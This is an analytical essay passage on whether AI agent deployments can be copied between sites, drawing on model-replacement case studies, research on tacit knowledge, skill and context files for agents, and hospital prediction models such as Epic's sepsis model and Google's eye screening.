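When a developer withdraws a model, a customer's routine can break even at a single site. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts et al., 2026) describes how Verint, a software company, replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering system that mainly helps call-center staff. The system handles about 5.3 million chats a month, and Verint has had to replace its model roughly every 12 months.

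Verint prompted the model to put its answers in a fixed format that other software could read. Two candidate models from OpenAI could not do this consistently, so Verint rejected them. Another, Qwen3-32B, had the same problem until engineers added examples of correctly formatted answers to the prompt. It then answered correctly more often than the old model, by an estimated 9.8 percentage points on Verint's own test and 6.4 on a public one. A smaller Amazon model scored 9.3 points lower than the old model on Verint's test.

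The engineers also tried to adapt the prompt to one of the other candidates, by hand and with automatic tools, but no version was clearly better. They concluded that the old prompt carried over "surprisingly well." Their tests were small, and many of the candidates were newer than Claude 3 Haiku, so greater general ability may have made up for any of the old model's habits that the prompt no longer produced.

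A better model can still disrupt a routine. On Verint's own test, the old model answered "I don't know" 11.7% of the time, compared with about 3% for Qwen3-32B. Suppose the wholesaler's manager learns which suppliers are careless from the doubtful bills the old agent sends her. If the new agent settles more of these bills itself, she may stop noticing a supplier's repeated mistakes, even if the agent handles each bill correctly.

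Records left by the old model can also influence its replacement. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) switched among nine models at the last turn of a conversation. In one test, the new model sometimes kept to its predecessor's answers instead of rereading the source text. The largest changes the study reports for that test were about 0.04 in either direction, and they depended on which model replaced which. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) also found modest differences. Agents running on three different models followed their instructions under pressure 93.8% to 97.1% of the time.

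These results suggest that many replacements will go well, but a firm needs evidence about its own tasks. Verint could compare each candidate with the old model because it was still available. Once a developer withdraws a model, the firm loses its working template and can consult only the records it has kept. The firm should save a large set of real requests and responses, including unusual ones, while the old model is still running.

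### Copying the whole software stack

Someone who shares Patel's view could reply that the second warehouse can copy the template, settings, serving software and harness as well as the weights and prompt, since all of it is software. This is a good reply for a firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines. The firm can buy the same chips, use arithmetic that does not depend on server load, and check its files automatically, which Intel could not do with its pipes. A complete copy would also include workarounds whose purpose nobody remembers. The two warehouses would then have to install later updates together, as Intel's factories did, or their systems would diverge.

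Engineers can therefore remove many of the differences described above, including missing markers, wrong settings and lost messages. They have less control over hardware. Anthropic uses three kinds of chips to get enough capacity in enough places. Different chips may round some numbers differently. Engineers can test whether quality is equal across them, but making the outputs identical may be too expensive or impossible.

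A firm that rents a closed model cannot access most of the stack, because the developer keeps the weights, the serving software and sometimes the model's private reasoning. Both warehouses can use the same service, which gives them the same stack without copying anything, but the developer can change it and may expose both sites to the same fault. Location can also limit the choice of model. Verint needed a model available in every region it served, and it had already excluded many candidates over licensing, hosting costs, or rules about where customers' data may be stored.

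Ownership also determines how long a copy lasts. A firm that has downloaded open weights can keep using them as long as its license and hardware allow, but a firm that rents a model needs either a contract that keeps the model available or a replacement it has already tested.

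## Local know-how that no one has written down

Suppose the wholesaler gives its second warehouse an exact copy of the invoice agent, including the serving software and the harness. A year later, the two agents no longer work the same way. The clerks at the second warehouse found that one supplier bills in boxes instead of plates and added a line about it to the prompt. A programmer wrote a short script that corrects the dates on another supplier's bills before the agent reads them. The agent has saved dozens of notes about discounts and late deliveries. The order system rejects some old item codes, so somebody created substitute codes in it. One clerk holds back the glassware supplier's bills every Friday because the driver usually brings a corrected version on Monday.

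Each change was small and sensible, and nobody described them all in one place. Evidence from franchises suggests that a new site should get a close copy working before it adapts anything, but even a site that does this will eventually make some changes. If the wholesaler wants a third warehouse to work like the second, its success will depend partly on where each piece of know-how is.

| Where the know-how is | Example | What happens at the third warehouse |
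|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The line about boxes | It arrives with the copied prompt, but without the reason for it |
| Script | The correction of dates | It arrives if someone remembers that the agent depends on it |
| Agent memory | Notes about discounts | They arrive, but may be wrong for other suppliers |
| Live system | The substitute item codes | They stay behind unless staff set them up again |
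| People | The clerk's Friday habit | It stays behind unless she mentions it |

Nobody has explained the prompt edit, the script or the notes, but they are all in files that a computer can copy exactly. The third warehouse can benefit from them without understanding them, just as Intel's factories could benefit from a bend in a pipe. The substitute codes are harder to copy because they are in the order system with the second warehouse's own orders. The clerk's habit isn't in any file, and the third warehouse may learn of it only after paying a wrong bill.

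Copying a file without the reasons behind it can also cause trouble later. If the supplier starts billing in single plates, the line about boxes will produce errors, and a manager who finds that line may not know whether it is safe to delete. If the wholesaler changes models, some of the prompt edits may work differently.

### What repair manuals leave out

The anthropologist Julian Orr studied this kind of know-how among photocopier technicians for his book *Talking about Machines* (1996). According to Books in Progress, Xerox's research center hired him in 1979 to provide technical support for two machines it was developing. By 1984 he was studying the company's service technicians, encouraged by John Seely Brown, who later wrote with Duguid about why knowledge moves unevenly within firms.

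Xerox gave its technicians manuals for diagnosing and repairing faults. *Talking About Machines by Julian Orr* (2008), a review of the book, reports that only novices relied on these manuals and that other technicians used them as a last resort. A copier has many parts that affect one another, and each can fail in several ways. Technicians often diagnosed faults by sound or touch, which is difficult to teach in writing. Colleagues taught them tricks, quick fixes and where the documentation was wrong.

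The technicians Orr studied passed on much of this know-how in "war stories" about difficult repairs. They told these stories over lunch, and also in front of a broken machine when they knew a lot about it but still could not tell what was wrong. A colleague's story about an earlier repair might then suggest an explanation. Orr found that they solved the most baffling faults by talking them over.

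In Collins's terms, some of this knowledge was relational, such as an error in a manual, which anyone can write down once a technician reports it. Recognizing a worn part by its sound is closer to somatic knowledge, although a recording might help a learner. Orr described how technicians worked but did not measure how much time their stories saved. Still, his account suggests that if a company trained an AI agent on its repair manuals, every copy of the agent would start with the source that experienced technicians used least.

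Service records might not include this know-how. If a technician fixes a paper jam by bending a spring but reports only that he cleared the jam, the company has no record of how he did it.

### What program code leaves out

The computer scientist Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that the people who maintain a program need more than its text, even though a computer can run it from the text alone. As programmers write a program, they develop what he called a theory of it, an understanding that lets them explain why it is designed as it is and respond sensibly to requests for changes.

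The main example in *Programming as Theory Building* is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can carry out. Group A had written the compiler, and group B wanted to extend it. According to the paper, group B was highly motivated and had the full program text and additional documentation. Yet in several major cases, group B overlooked facilities the compiler already had and proposed patches that would have ruined its power and simplicity. Members of group A saw the problem immediately and suggested simple solutions that fit the existing structure.

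The documentation discussed the neglected facilities at length, but group B's members failed to see that the information applied to their problem. Naur thought that programmers have to recognize when a new demand resembles one the program can already handle. According to *Programming as Theory Building*, a later summary of the essay, he held that nobody can reduce such similarities to criteria, just as nobody can do so for similarities between faces, tunes or tastes of wine. Polanyi had used faces to make much the same point.

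Naur also described a program as dying when the team that understands it breaks up. The program may keep running and producing useful results for years. Its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. To revive it, a new team has to rebuild the theory.

One compiler is not enough to show that a theory is impossible to write down. Better documentation or more time might have helped group B, and programmers learn to maintain code whose authors have left. Naur's distinction between running a program and changing it is still useful for copied agents. The third warehouse can run the date-correcting script on its first day, but it will need someone who understands the script when a supplier changes the layout of its bills.

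### Inferring guidance from what experts do

If experts cannot explain their skill, a firm might learn more from records of their work than from interviews. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with math tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They used 700 conversations between tutors and children in first to fifth grade, each ending with a child's mistake. For every mistake, the data included a novice tutor's reply and one an expert wrote later. The researchers who collected the data had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a guide with three steps: identify the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify its purpose.

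Cho and colleagues gave 320 of these conversations to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. It produced a guide with eight steps, such as acknowledging the student's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. For comparison, the model also wrote one guide without seeing any conversations and another that drew on the conversations but was limited to three steps.

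The researchers then recruited people with no experience of tutoring math and randomly assigned them to five groups, four of which received a guide. Everyone saw the same three examples of expert replies before writing replies to five mistakes. GPT-4o rated each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The gap in the table is the average expert score minus the average novice score, so a smaller gap means the novices came closer to the experts.

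| Guide the novices received | People | Gap in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 | 0.13 to 1.56 |
| Written by the model without conversations | 85 | 0.48 | −0.24 to 1.21 |
| Based on interviews with experts | 87 | 0.43 | −0.28 to 1.13 |
| Inferred from conversations, three steps | 94 | 0.46 | −0.25 to 1.18 |
| Inferred from conversations, free format | 91 | −0.09 | −0.78 to 0.61 |

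Novices with the free-format guide did best. Their gap with the experts was 0.52 points smaller than with the interview-based guide and 0.93 points smaller than with no guide. The confidence interval is wide, so they may still have been somewhat worse than the experts, or somewhat better. The model's other two guides did not beat the interview-based one, so doing better apparently required both giving the model the conversations and letting it choose the format.

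In a separate experiment, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself and scored 0.25 points higher with free-format guides inferred from conversations than with the interview-based guide. When it had only one to three conversations to learn from, the results were unstable and near or below the experts' level. The main findings held with two newer Claude models, but not with the weaker Claude 3 Haiku, whose replies were no better with a guide it had inferred than with none.

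The ratings are a weakness. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of 40 replies, and their rankings had an overall correlation of 0.71 with GPT-4o's. The correlation was 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, which presumably matters more for learning math. Nobody tested whether the children would have learned more. GPT-4o's own replies also scored higher than the experts' when it used either kind of guide inferred from conversations. Its replies may have been better, or the ratings may have favored a style the model produces easily.

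Most of the novices' advantage came from caring. The free-format guide reduced the caring gap by 0.82 points more than the interview-based guide, while the difference in usefulness was too small to distinguish from chance. About 60% of replies from novices with the free-format guide began with a remark such as "Good try," compared with about 40% from those whose guide the model had written without conversations. But the experts had been able to mention encouragement, since their guide listed it among about ten possible strategies. The novices may have found one concrete instruction easier to follow than a long list of options.

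When GPT-4o wrote replies using general teaching tips from college websites, its overall scores were not significantly different from its scores with the free-format guides, although the replies were less useful. The free-format guides therefore contained something specific to math tutoring, but general tips provided much of the same benefit in warmth.

Uneven exclusions also make the comparison with the unguided group less reliable. The researchers recruited 100 people for each group and excluded those who ignored the instructions or failed a question about the guide's contents. The guided groups lost between 6 and 15 people each, while the unguided group lost only one, probably because it had no guide to answer questions about. The remaining people in the guided groups may therefore have been more attentive on average. This is less of a problem when comparing the free-format and interview-based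 guides, since those groups lost 9 and 13 people.

Cho and colleagues concluded that the model had uncovered tacit knowledge that the experts could not state. Their results better support a more practical claim, that a firm can turn records of expert work into helpful training material without asking the experts to explain what they do. The firm needs those records, though, and someone who bends a copier spring doesn't leave one, unlike a tutor who works by text message.

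### Interviewing a whole company

Some unwritten knowledge is easy to state, but finding out who has it is difficult. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that asks employees what the columns in a company's data table mean. After each reply, the agent updates and scores its description of the table, looks for gaps, and decides whether to continue or move on. If an employee recommends a colleague, it asks that colleague next.

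They tested the agent in 864 simulations of companies with different sizes and structures, in which language models also played the employees. At the start of each simulation, one specialist knew everything about the table. Facts then spread between colleagues like an infection, at a rate that declined over time:

β(t) = β₀e^(−γt)

Here β₀ is the initial rate of spread and γ determines how quickly it declines. If γ is 0.5 per week, for example, the rate after four weeks is about 14% of its initial value. As a result, hardly anyone knew all the facts, though many employees knew a few. The agent recovered the complete description 94.9% of the time and could do so without speaking to the specialist.

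This is a test of collecting relational knowledge, because the simulated employees could put each fact into words. Zuin and colleagues did not try the agent in a real company, where employees may be busy, give wrong answers, or, like Orr's technicians, have trouble describing a sound. The agent's approach could find the clerk's Friday habit if someone thought to ask about late payments. But the agent had a list of columns to fill in, and nobody at the second warehouse has a similar list of the habits that matter.

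### Whether agents can write their own instructions

An agent could save staff some trouble by writing down its own know-how. Many harnesses let agents use skill files, which are folders of instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts and examples. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skill files on 87 tasks in fields such as natural science, finance, cybersecurity and office work. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the average share of tasks completed rose from 33.9% without skill files to 50.5% with files that people had prepared. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

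These gains are probably larger than a firm would see on tasks chosen at random, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skill files made no measurable difference. The files lowered the average score on 13 of the 87 tasks. In some of these cases, a file prescribed an elaborate method where the agent's usual approach worked better. Short and medium-length files raised scores by about 19 to 22 points. The longest files raised them by only 0.7 points, but just five tasks had files that long.

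For three of the combinations, the researchers also had an agent write skill files, then gave those files to a fresh agent for the task. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Harness and model | No skill files | Files written by an agent | Files prepared by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

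Li and colleagues examined some of the runs to find out why the agents' own files did so badly. In one task, calculating the mass of a scanned object, the file had the wrong unit for the measurements, millimeters. The next agent ran the accompanying script without questioning it, and its answer was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimeter reading as well. In another task, the agent spent so long writing the skill file that it never did the actual work. The clearest success was a file that listed the exact faults in one web page, which made it an answer key rather than a reusable skill.

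With Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the new files in 10 of the 12 runs the researchers examined. Unopened files cannot help, but they should not do much harm either, so this does not explain why these two combinations scored more than 11 points lower than with no files. The runs may have differed in some other way. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on skill files, cites an earlier version of the benchmark in which agents' own files lowered scores by only 1.3 points on average, and calls for independent replication.

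The test was also limited because the first agent was told not to solve the task, so it had to write instructions before doing the work. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether an agent could write a good guide after handling 500 invoices and seeing which of its decisions the manager reversed.

Researchers are also developing methods for agents to revise their skill files. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) tested one on the current SkillsBench tasks, but noted that the method's scores were not directly comparable with those of two earlier methods because the tasks had changed.

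Finding the right file becomes harder as a collection grows. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) used 84 tasks from SkillsBench to compare several conditions. The researchers told the agent to load the right files, left the choice to the agent, mixed the right files with irrelevant ones, or had the agent search a collection of about 34,000. Performance dropped substantially as agents had to do more of the choosing. A company that saves every useful instruction may therefore end up with a library that its agents use badly.

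### Instructions for one codebase

Unlike skill files, which usually describe a type of task, a context file describes one workplace. Programmers put context files, with names such as AGENTS.md, in a project's repository (the folder that contains its code) so that coding agents can learn how the project works. These files are a good test of local know-how because programmers use them to record conventions that a newcomer would not know.

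Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had already written context files. The developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4%, and model-written files lowered it by 2%. Neither change was statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of file was. On 300 tasks from better-known projects, model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5%. Model-written files also increased the cost of running the agents by 20% to 23%, because the agents searched more files and ran more tests.

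In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran a smaller experiment with 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its attempts without a context file and 55.6% with the full file in its prompt. For Codex, the figures were 58.8% and 56.9%. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. It had only a 57% chance of detecting even a true effect of 30 percentage points.

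Khatri also examined attempts that had nearly succeeded and found that the agents had usually chosen a poor design or made an implementation mistake. In one case, the agent should have renewed a login before it expired but wrote code that reacted after a failure. A file of facts about the project would not have supplied that judgment. Similarly, Naur's group B had the documentation but did not see which part of the existing design to use.

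However, a context file can be useful without raising the success rate. One project's file warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, which is the sort of tip one of Orr's technicians might have given a new colleague over lunch. With this warning, Claude Code ran the full set less often, and its average time per task fell from about 45 minutes to 34. The result covers only five tasks, and Khatri found it while exploring the data, so it needs confirmation.

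Both studies may also have missed some benefits of local know-how, because they counted a task as successful if the agent's code passed a set of tests, which may not check whether the code followed the project's customs. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents followed instructions about which tools to use. Agents used a tool called uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. A firm that cares about such customs may want to write them down even if the agent would have produced working code without them. Gloaguen and colleagues recommended including only instructions that the agent needs and cannot find elsewhere in the project.

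In *Knowledge Activation*, Bakal (2026) proposed a more ambitious system, in which a company divides its know-how into small linked units. Each unit gives an agent instructions for a task, the tools and rules that apply, and a way to check the result. Yahoo, where Bakal works, has introduced 87 such units. In an anonymous survey of 67 engineers there, respondents reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. This suggests the engineers liked the system, but they estimated the time saved themselves, and a survey cannot show whether the agents made fewer mistakes than with ordinary instructions.

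### Saving a note and changing the weights

Skill and context files leave a model's weights unchanged, and so does agent memory. If m stands for the notes that the harness gives the model along with the task, the probability of response y becomes

P(y | s, m, x; W)

where s is the prompt, x is the task and W is the weights, as before. When the invoice agent saves a note about a discount, it changes what m may contain next time. Further training would change W instead, and could affect the agent's response to any task, including those that have nothing to do with discounts.

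A saved note is useful only if three things happen. The agent must record the right lesson, the harness must supply the note when it is relevant, and the agent must apply it correctly. If the probabilities of these steps are r, f and a, each assuming that the earlier steps went well, the chance that a lesson helps next time is

u = r × f × a

If, for illustration, r = 0.9, f = 0.6 and a = 0.9, then u is about 0.49, so an agent that does each step fairly well could still fail to use about half of what it has learned. In the SkillsBench runs, agents failed at each step. One recorded a false rule about millimeters, others never opened the files, and another followed a script it should have questioned.

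With training, the model doesn't have to find a note, because the lesson becomes part of how it responds. Training may also capture patterns that nobody has put into words. If the manager's past decisions show that she is stricter with new suppliers, a model trained on enough of them might learn to be stricter too, even if she never stated the rule. But one afternoon's exception about plates is a poor basis for training, and training examples could also teach the model something nobody intended. Li and colleagues describe training a separate model for each field as expensive and damaging to the model's general abilities.

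Continual learning means updating a model repeatedly from new experience without losing what it already knows. A model that did this reliably might come to resemble an employee who improves over years in a job. The experiments with skill and context files do not test this ability, because the agents did not learn by updating their weights. A model that does well with a skill file can use instructions, but it may not have been able to learn the same skill by doing the work.

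Both methods make local learning easier to copy than a technician's experience. The wholesaler can give the third warehouse the notes from the second, or a copy of the weights of a model it trained there. Patel expected copies of an AI worker to pool what each had learned, and combining their notes is a simple way to start. But a rule learned at one warehouse may be wrong at another. If the first warehouse's note about the extra plates omits the supplier's name, an agent elsewhere may start paying for plates that nobody agreed to buy.

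The staff could reduce this risk by recording in each note the supplier, the date, the reason and who approved the exception. They could then check each note before using it at another site, and delete it when the agreement ends. A habit from training is harder to remove because it isn't stored in one place in the weights. The developer would have to train the model again and test whether the habit was gone.

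## The people, records and relationships around a copied AI workforce

An agent with sound notes and well-trained weights can still do badly at a new site because the site is different. The records may be incomplete, the staff may be too busy to act on the agent's output, or the customers may expect different treatment. Hospitals offer some of the best evidence, because hundreds have installed the same prediction software and researchers have compared its output with patient outcomes. These programs are much narrower than today's AI agents, but both depend on local records and on people responding to their output.

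### One sepsis model in many hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the electronic health record company Epic Systems released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this first version used fixed coefficients, so every hospital that installed it had the same formula.

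Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis scores on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical center. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

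Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis, which can change how accurate the same scores look. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

That disagreement cannot explain why results varied between hospitals within a single study. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained separate figures for nine hospitals in one such study, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72. The two lowest results came from the hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12% of patients, while the hospital with the least, 4%, tied for the highest. The pattern was loose, though, as one hospital with 8.2% sepsis reached 0.70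 and another with 6.5% reached only 0.60. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people.

A copied model can keep its accuracy in new places. Patel and colleagues also pooled seven studies of an Epic model that predicts which patients will deteriorate. The average AUROC was 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 at Epic's own three test sites. But individual results ranged from 0.63, in a group of COVID-19 patients, to 0.85.

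A hospital can also change after it installs a model. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a jump in sepsis alerts when the pandemic began, even though hospitals had fewer patients because they had canceled elective surgery.

Even a model that detects a disease equally well everywhere will be less useful where the disease is rare. Suppose a share p of patients has sepsis, and the model flags a fraction s of them and a fraction f of everyone else. The share of flagged patients who really have sepsis, called the positive predictive value (PPV), is

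PPV = sp / [sp + f(1 − p)]

Suppose an alert flags 60% of patients who have sepsis and 10% of those who don't. At a hospital where 7% of all patients have sepsis, about 31% of flagged patients have it. At a hospital where only 2% have it, the figure is about 11%. Nurses at the second hospital must check about nine flagged patients to find one case, and they may reasonably start to ignore the alerts.

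### The retrained version

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can retrain on its own records. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organizations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it first. For the comparison, they found the score cutoff at each site that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

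| Health system | AUROC | Score that caught 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis patients excluded for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, but the sites still differed considerably. If Michigan had used Emory's alert threshold of 37, it would have missed more than 40% of its cases. Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. A hospital therefore has to set its own threshold, even after retraining the model.

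Differences between patients probably explain some of the variation in AUROC. The model did better where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department, and sepsis that develops later in a hospital stay is harder to predict. The missing blood counts are a workflow problem. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30.1% of sepsis patients met the criteria within that hour and had no blood count, so the model could give no reliable warning. Faster blood tests might help these patients without any change to the model.

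Staff must also handle false alarms. When Wong and colleagues counted individual scores instead of patients, they found that a hospital would have to check or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours. They suggested silencing repeated alerts and having nurses screen patients at the bedside, which each hospital must organize for itself. The study did not test whether the alerts reduced deaths, and because every site had retrained the model, it cannot show how an unadjusted copy would have performed.

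### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's eye-screening system shows more clearly that a model can be accurate while the service around it runs into problems. The system looks for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness if not caught early. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reported in 2020 that Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, and a result could take ten weeks. Google's system could in principle give one in under ten minutes.

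For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the system. The visits took place over eight months, according to *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), by Beede, a researcher at Google. The developers had trained the system on high-quality images and designed it to reject poor ones. Nurses often worked in bad light and photographed dozens of patients an hour, and according to MIT Technology Review, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

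At first, patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This frustrated nurses, especially when they could see no sign of disease, and they sometimes lost time retaking or editing the pictures. Slow internet connections also delayed the uploads. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., and the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

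The model itself compared well with specialists. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested it at nine primary care sites in Thailand and analyzed results from 7,651 patients. For sight-threatening disease, the model was 94.7% accurate and the retina specialists who reviewed the same images were 93.5% accurate, a difference that chance could explain. The model caught 91.4% of these cases and the specialists 84.8%. Google helped fund the study. Because the study excluded people whose eyes nurses could not photograph, its results are good evidence of how well the model assesses images but provide little information about patients for whom the screening process failed earlier.

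Google's team dealt with part of the problem by having eye specialists review rejected images alongside the patient's medical records, so a poor photograph no longer led automatically to a referral. Beede wrote that this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety. But it took more of the specialists' time, which the system was supposed to save. A clinic with better lighting and a faster connection would have needed less of their help to use the same model.

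### What production agents need from their surroundings

Companies that use AI agents also rely on the people and software around those agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) combined 20 interviews with a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom worked on agents already in use. It concluded that practitioners make agents reliable mainly through the design of the whole system, and less through advances in algorithms. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) summarizes some of that study's results: 68% of the agents ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, 70% used off-the-shelf models with prompts instead of further training, and 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate their work.

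Agents have improved quickly since that survey, so the limit of ten steps is probably out of date for many of them. The figure for human evaluation matters more to a company that wants to copy an AI workforce. If reviewers at the first site catch an agent's mistakes, its good record there is partly due to them, and the same agent will get worse results at a second site with weaker reviewers.

The first site may also be unable to explain what its reviewers look for. In a survey of 27 AI product companies for *AlphaEval* (2026), about a quarter had no explicit criteria for evaluating their products, and 70% left testing to developers as a side task. Nearly two-thirds had little confidence that model updates improved their products. The sample is small and covers only companies that build AI products, but it suggests that even when software does the work, the standard for good work is often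 tacit knowledge held by developers, which is not copied along with the agent.

Reviewers also need authority. Someone at the new site has to decide which records the agent may read, how much money it may commit, and who can overrule it. If it makes an expensive mistake, someone has to correct the accounts, tell the customer and bear the cost. Once people have made these decisions, the software can enforce them and log who approved what, but the first site's decisions may not suit the new site's staff, contracts or tolerance for risk.

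### A billing department moves to a second company

The following example is invented. Alder is an office-cleaning company whose billing department consists of AI agents and two human supervisors. The agents turn records of completed jobs into invoices, match payments to them, remind customers whose payments are late and answer queries. They issue 10,000 invoices a month and refer 2% of them to the supervisors, who spend 15 minutes on each of these 200 cases, or 50 hours a month in total. Birch, a similar company in another city, buys a copy of the department.

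| What happens at Birch | Parts of the department |
|---|---|
| Duplicates exactly | Weights, general prompts, harness, scripts, invoice layouts and written procedures |
| Birch must reconnect | Job records, customer list, accounting system, bank account, email, permissions and the names of people who approve credits |
| Birch's agents and staff must learn again | Which customers pay late but reliably, which discounts nobody wrote down, and which complaints are serious |
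| Nobody can duplicate | Alder's licence to collect debts, its bank's approval, its reputation and its customers' trust |

Copying the first group takes an afternoon. Alder leaves out the agents' notes about individual customers because they are confidential. The copied agents therefore have Alder's methods but lack much of the local knowledge that made the originals good at their work.

Reconnecting the systems reveals that Birch's records often lack order numbers because its cleaners forget to enter them. Many of its larger customers refuse to pay an invoice without one. In the first month, the agents correctly refer 8% of invoices to people. Birch also issues 10,000 invoices, so its supervisors have 800 cases to review, which is 200 hours of work when the company had planned for 50 hours. They start approving cases without reading them, so the department makes more mistakes, even though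 a test of the agents alone would find no difference from Alder.

The agents also have to learn how Birch treats its customers. At Alder, they send a stern reminder once a payment is 30 days late. Birch's largest customer is a hospital that has always paid two months late, under an understanding that isn't in the contract. When the agents send it the same reminder, the hospital complains to Birch's sales manager, who has known about the arrangement for years. Knowing how firmly to press an old customer is an example of what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, and a reminder that is appropriate at Alder may be rude at Birch.

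Birch could have found this particular arrangement without interviewing anyone. If the agents had studied two years of payments before they started work, they would have seen that the hospital always pays two months late. They might not have learned that a reminder would offend the hospital, because no one had ever sent it one. If they had also practiced on old invoices, they would have noticed the missing order numbers in time for Birch to hire help or persuade the cleaners to enter them.

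Then an agent at Birch credits a customer with $40,000 instead of $4,000. Under the copied procedure, it must report such errors to Alder's finance director, who has no authority over Birch's accounts. Birch, Alder and the model's developer may all have reasons to think someone else should pay for the loss. Alder's long experience with the agents doesn't settle who should pay, because at Alder the customer, the supervisors and the finance director were dealing with one company.

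The last group in the table contains things that other people granted. If local law requires a licence to collect debts, Birch must apply for its own. Alder's customers stopped checking its invoices line by line after several years without errors. Birch's customers have no such history with the new department, and after the stern reminder and the wrong credit they may check more carefully than before.

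### Copying a whole digital organization

One reply is that Birch had trouble because it copied only part of an organization. In the all-AI company that Patel imagined, the conversations, approvals and customer histories would also be in files, so the company could copy them along with its workers. As agents replaced supervisors and sales managers, less know-how would remain in people's heads. An all-AI company could also avoid connecting its agents to an older company's systems. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites David Oks's suggestion that fully automated firms are more likely to displace human labor than existing companies that adopt AI are.

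This reply holds when the copy continues the same business. After a fire, an all-digital Alder could restore its billing department from a backup in another city, with every customer's history intact. It could also test a new rule by replaying last year's invoices through a private copy to see whether the rule disrupts the results. If Alder opened a branch that served existing customers through the same accounts, the branch could use nearly everything the first office had learned.

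The reply also has some merit when the business is new. Epic's second sepsis model did better than the first at all four health systems after each had retrained it on local records. Retraining was not the only change, so the improvement can't all be credited to it, but the case suggests that a company can make local learning part of a standard installation. By the tenth customer, Alder might have a program that checks for missing order numbers, analyzes past payments and proposes suitable permissions. Much of what Birch had to reconnect or relearn would then take days instead of months.

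Copying everything works less well once two copies deal with the outside world. Suppose Alder duplicates its whole billing department at midnight. By nine in the morning, a customer has paid one invoice and disputed another, and only the original has received the messages. If both copies kept working for Alder, they could demand the same payment twice, so they would need to share one set of current records. If the second copy went to work for Birch, it would arrive with a complete history of Alder's customers and no records of Birch's.

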